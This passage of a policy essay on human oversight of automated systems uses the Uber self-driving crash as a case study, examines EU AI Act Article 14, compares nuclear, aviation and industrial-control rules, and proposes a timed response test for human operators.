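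| 0.02 | Vasquez takes hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary emergency braking, and relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test software was driving.

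The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate the car needed about 29 metres to stop, so it had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact. The software therefore had 4.2 seconds after the first detection to brake or warn Vasquez. The alert came 1.2 seconds too late for anyone to stop the car.

Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The NTSB found that she spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up only about a second before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television programme, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was checking work messages on another device. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

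The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to a poor safety culture. A few months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

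In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez may have been able to act. But Uber gave one person a task that vigilance research since Mackworth's radar studies had shown people do badly, then removed the colleague and the automatic brake that might have compensated. The case therefore supports a weaker version of Elish's argument, in which the operator shares the fault but is the only one to face criminal punishment. After the crash, Uber made changes it could have made beforehand. It removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on, restored the second operator and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

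### Duties that a person can carry out

Defenders of oversight can reply that the fault lies in badly specified duties. "Watch the system and intervene if necessary" doesn't specify what an operator should look for or how long they have, and after an accident it can be applied to almost any failure. For the fuel tank's slower flow, the company could instead write, "When the independent alarm sounds at 120 cm below the overflow, close the inlet valve within 27 minutes." It would also have to keep the alarm working and make sure no other task prevents the operator from responding.

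If the tank then overflows because the alarm was broken, the people who maintain the alarm are responsible. If the operator was busy with another emergency that the manager had also assigned to them, the manager is responsible. The operator is at fault only if the alarm worked, nothing else prevented a response and they still did nothing. At the faster flow, the company cannot write a duty that anyone could carry out, so whoever approved the transfer without an automatic shut-off is responsible. That person probably had months to decide, which gave them more meaningful control than an operator could have had.

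This answer works well for foreseen failures but less well for the unforeseen ones Billings had in mind, because nobody can write specific instructions for those in advance. A company can ask operators to do their best in such cases, but it should not count on their success or punish them for failing. It may also write a duty that looks feasible but has never been tested, so Green's demand for evidence still applies, however precise the duty is.

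### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out the main requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

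Several clauses affect how quickly a supervisor can act:

- **Understanding.** The supervisor must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies. This can shorten diagnosis.
- **Automation bias.** The supervisor must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a weak remedy when checking takes longer than the process allows.
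- **Override.** The supervisor must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. This helps with a temperature target that changes slowly, but nobody can reverse an overflow.
- **Stop.** The supervisor must be able to intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The button does not make a slow valve close faster, and an aircraft in flight has no such halt.

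Article 14 does not set a response time or require anyone to measure one. It is more specific about some systems that identify people from biometric data, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

The article can still reasonably be read as requiring that a person be able to act in time. It requires effective oversight aimed at preventing or minimising risks, which a supervisor who always acts too late cannot provide. But the requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that automatic protection covers the fast failures and that people need to handle only the slow ones. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) interprets the Act as permitting fully automated operation. It proposes full automation for tasks such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, where people are too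 slow, and human approval before high-consequence actions such as restoring service.

The rules probably require a provider who relies on a person as a safeguard to make that safeguard work, but let the provider choose how to prove it. Technical standards could supply the missing test. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international specification that covers the transfer of control and how to verify it. Under the AI Act, however, companies are presumed to comply only if they follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has published for this purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026, records that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready and that the rest were still under development.

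### Which infrastructure the Act covers, and when

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A learned controller that a private utility installs in 2027 could therefore run for years without having to comply with Article 14.

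The critical infrastructure category covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines add that the deployer must be designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same AI system could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another. Chemical plants and petrol depots are not on the list, so an AI controller for the fuel tank would probably fall outside this category, though it might be covered as part of a regulated product.

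The 2026 amendment also changed what counts as a safety component. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. According to the amendment's introduction, systems intended solely to optimise performance or automate a task do not have a safety function. But an optimising controller may cause an accident if it fails, so the second part of the definition could still cover it.

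The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how fine the distinctions are:

| AI system | High-risk in the draft examples? |
|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights after monitoring traffic | Yes |
| Measures water pressure | Yes |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Warns grid operators of a possible outage so that they can switch loads | No |
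| Forecasts electricity demand, with safety handled separately | No |
| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No |

The Commission excludes the outage warning partly because it does not act by itself and only gives operators more options. This reason is questionable because Article 14 treats automation bias as a particular concern for systems that make recommendations, and an operator who depends on warnings may miss an outage that the system fails to predict. If the Commission keeps these examples, many of the tools operators rely on when time is short will not have to meet the article's requirements.

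### Rules for reactors, aircraft and industrial control

US nuclear rules are the most specific about who may act. Only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls, and one must be present at them whenever the reactor is running. Nobody may operate other equipment that affects the reactor's power without a licensed operator's knowledge and consent, which would make it hard to let an AI system change the power freely. In an emergency, a senior operator can approve a departure from the plant's licence if one is immediately needed to protect the public. The protection system must start automatically when the plant approaches its limits, so operators can hold this authority without having to react quickly.

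Nuclear rules also come closest to testing whether people can act in time. When a utility wants to rely on a manual action to back up digital protection equipment, NRC review guidance calls for an analysis showing that the time available exceeds the time required by a margin. Operating crews then have to demonstrate the action in a realistic simulator. This goes further than Britain's fixed half hour because it measures what crews do, although they know they are being tested.

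These rules may change. On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed more flexible, performance-based requirements for almost every stage of a reactor's life. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal that would amend eight parts of the federal regulations, including the part that contains the operator rules above. Performance-based rules set the result a company must achieve but not the method, so evidence about response times would matter more if such rules replaced detailed requirements. In a separate proposal for very small reactors, the NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). A plant with no operator on site would need different rules about who may act.

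Guidance in a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides authority according to three levels of AI. At level 1, AI assists a person who makes the decisions. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, which takes two forms. In cooperation, the simpler form, the AI carries out tasks that the person has assigned and can take back. In collaboration, the person and the AI work on a problem together and can change the division of work as they go. Level 3 covers more advanced automation, with little or no human supervision.

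EASA asks applicants to show how people and AI share tasks, and to evaluate the arrangement with users. Applicants also have to decide when an explanation should appear, based partly on how urgent the situation is. This is useful because a pilot cannot read a paragraph during a collision warning. But the guidance sets no general limit on how long a pilot or controller may take to respond. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at levels 1 and 2. Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply to aviation directly, but the 2026 amendment requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components.

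For industrial plants, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partners from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and equipment that control physical processes. The guidance keeps people responsible for safety and advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It recommends testing AI before it affects a live process, keeping a way to bypass it, and making sure operators retain the skills to work without it. These recommendations are sensible but voluntary, and they set no deadline for a human response.

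| Rules | Who may act | What a company must show | Is a response time tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | Automatic protection and licensed operators | That protection works and that credited manual actions fit the time available | Yes, for some manual actions |
| European aviation guidance | A person with AI help, or both under a defined division of tasks | That the division and the explanations suit the users | No general limit |
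| Industrial-control guidance | AI within limits, under human responsibility | Nothing by law | No |
| Article 14 | Left to the provider and deployer | That people can understand, override and stop the system | No |

### A test an inspector could apply

An inspector could begin by asking the company to list every accident that it relies on a person to prevent. For each one, the company would name the person, the signal they will receive, the action they must take and the last moment at which it can work. The inspector would then stage the disturbance in a simulator, or on the real plant with its automatic trips active, and time 29 attempts. The company passes if

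time available ≥ slowest of the 29 attempts + time for the process to respond

Both sides start from the beginning of the disturbance, so a late alarm counts against the company. The number 29 comes from the one-in-ten failure rate that safety analysts typically assume for operators. If people failed more often than that, the chance of 29 independent attempts all succeeding would be below 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. A plant that can manage only ten successful attempts has shown with the same confidence that its failure rate is below about 26%, and should get less credit for its operators.

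The conditions of the attempts matter as much as their number. Operators should face them without warning during ordinary shifts, while doing their usual work and dealing with all the alarms that the real event would cause. In some attempts, the AI should give a confident wrong answer. The inspector should spread the attempts across operators and over several months, so that nobody expects the next one. Similar plants could pool their results.

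The median operator at the fuel tank takes 11 minutes. With the spread that Xiao and colleagues used for nuclear operators, the slowest of 29 would typically take about 19 minutes, or 22 when the valve's time is included.

| Flow and alarm | Time available | Typical time required in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower flow, 60 cm below the overflow | 15 minutes | 22 minutes | Fail |
| Slower flow, 120 cm below | 30 minutes | 22 minutes | Pass |
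| Faster flow, 120 cm below | 3 minutes | 22 minutes | Fail |

The inspector should also press the stop button in the worst conditions in which the company allows the AI to run, and time how long the process takes to become safe.

Uber would probably have failed this test. Its safety drivers had to start braking within 4.2 seconds of when the car first detected Herzberg, and the alert came too late to help them. If they missed hazards as often as Mackworth's observers missed double steps in their first half hour, the chance of 29 successes in a row would have been about 0.6%. Driving is a different task, so the true chance could be much higher, but Uber had no such test to show that it was.

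A company that fails should have to slow the process, give an earlier warning or install automatic protection whose worst mistake people can accept. Until it does, it should not be allowed to name the operator as a safeguard, and the manager who approved the arrangement should be held responsible for an accident the operator could not prevent. If the company passes and an operator later ignores a working alarm while having no other tasks, it is fair to hold the operator responsible.
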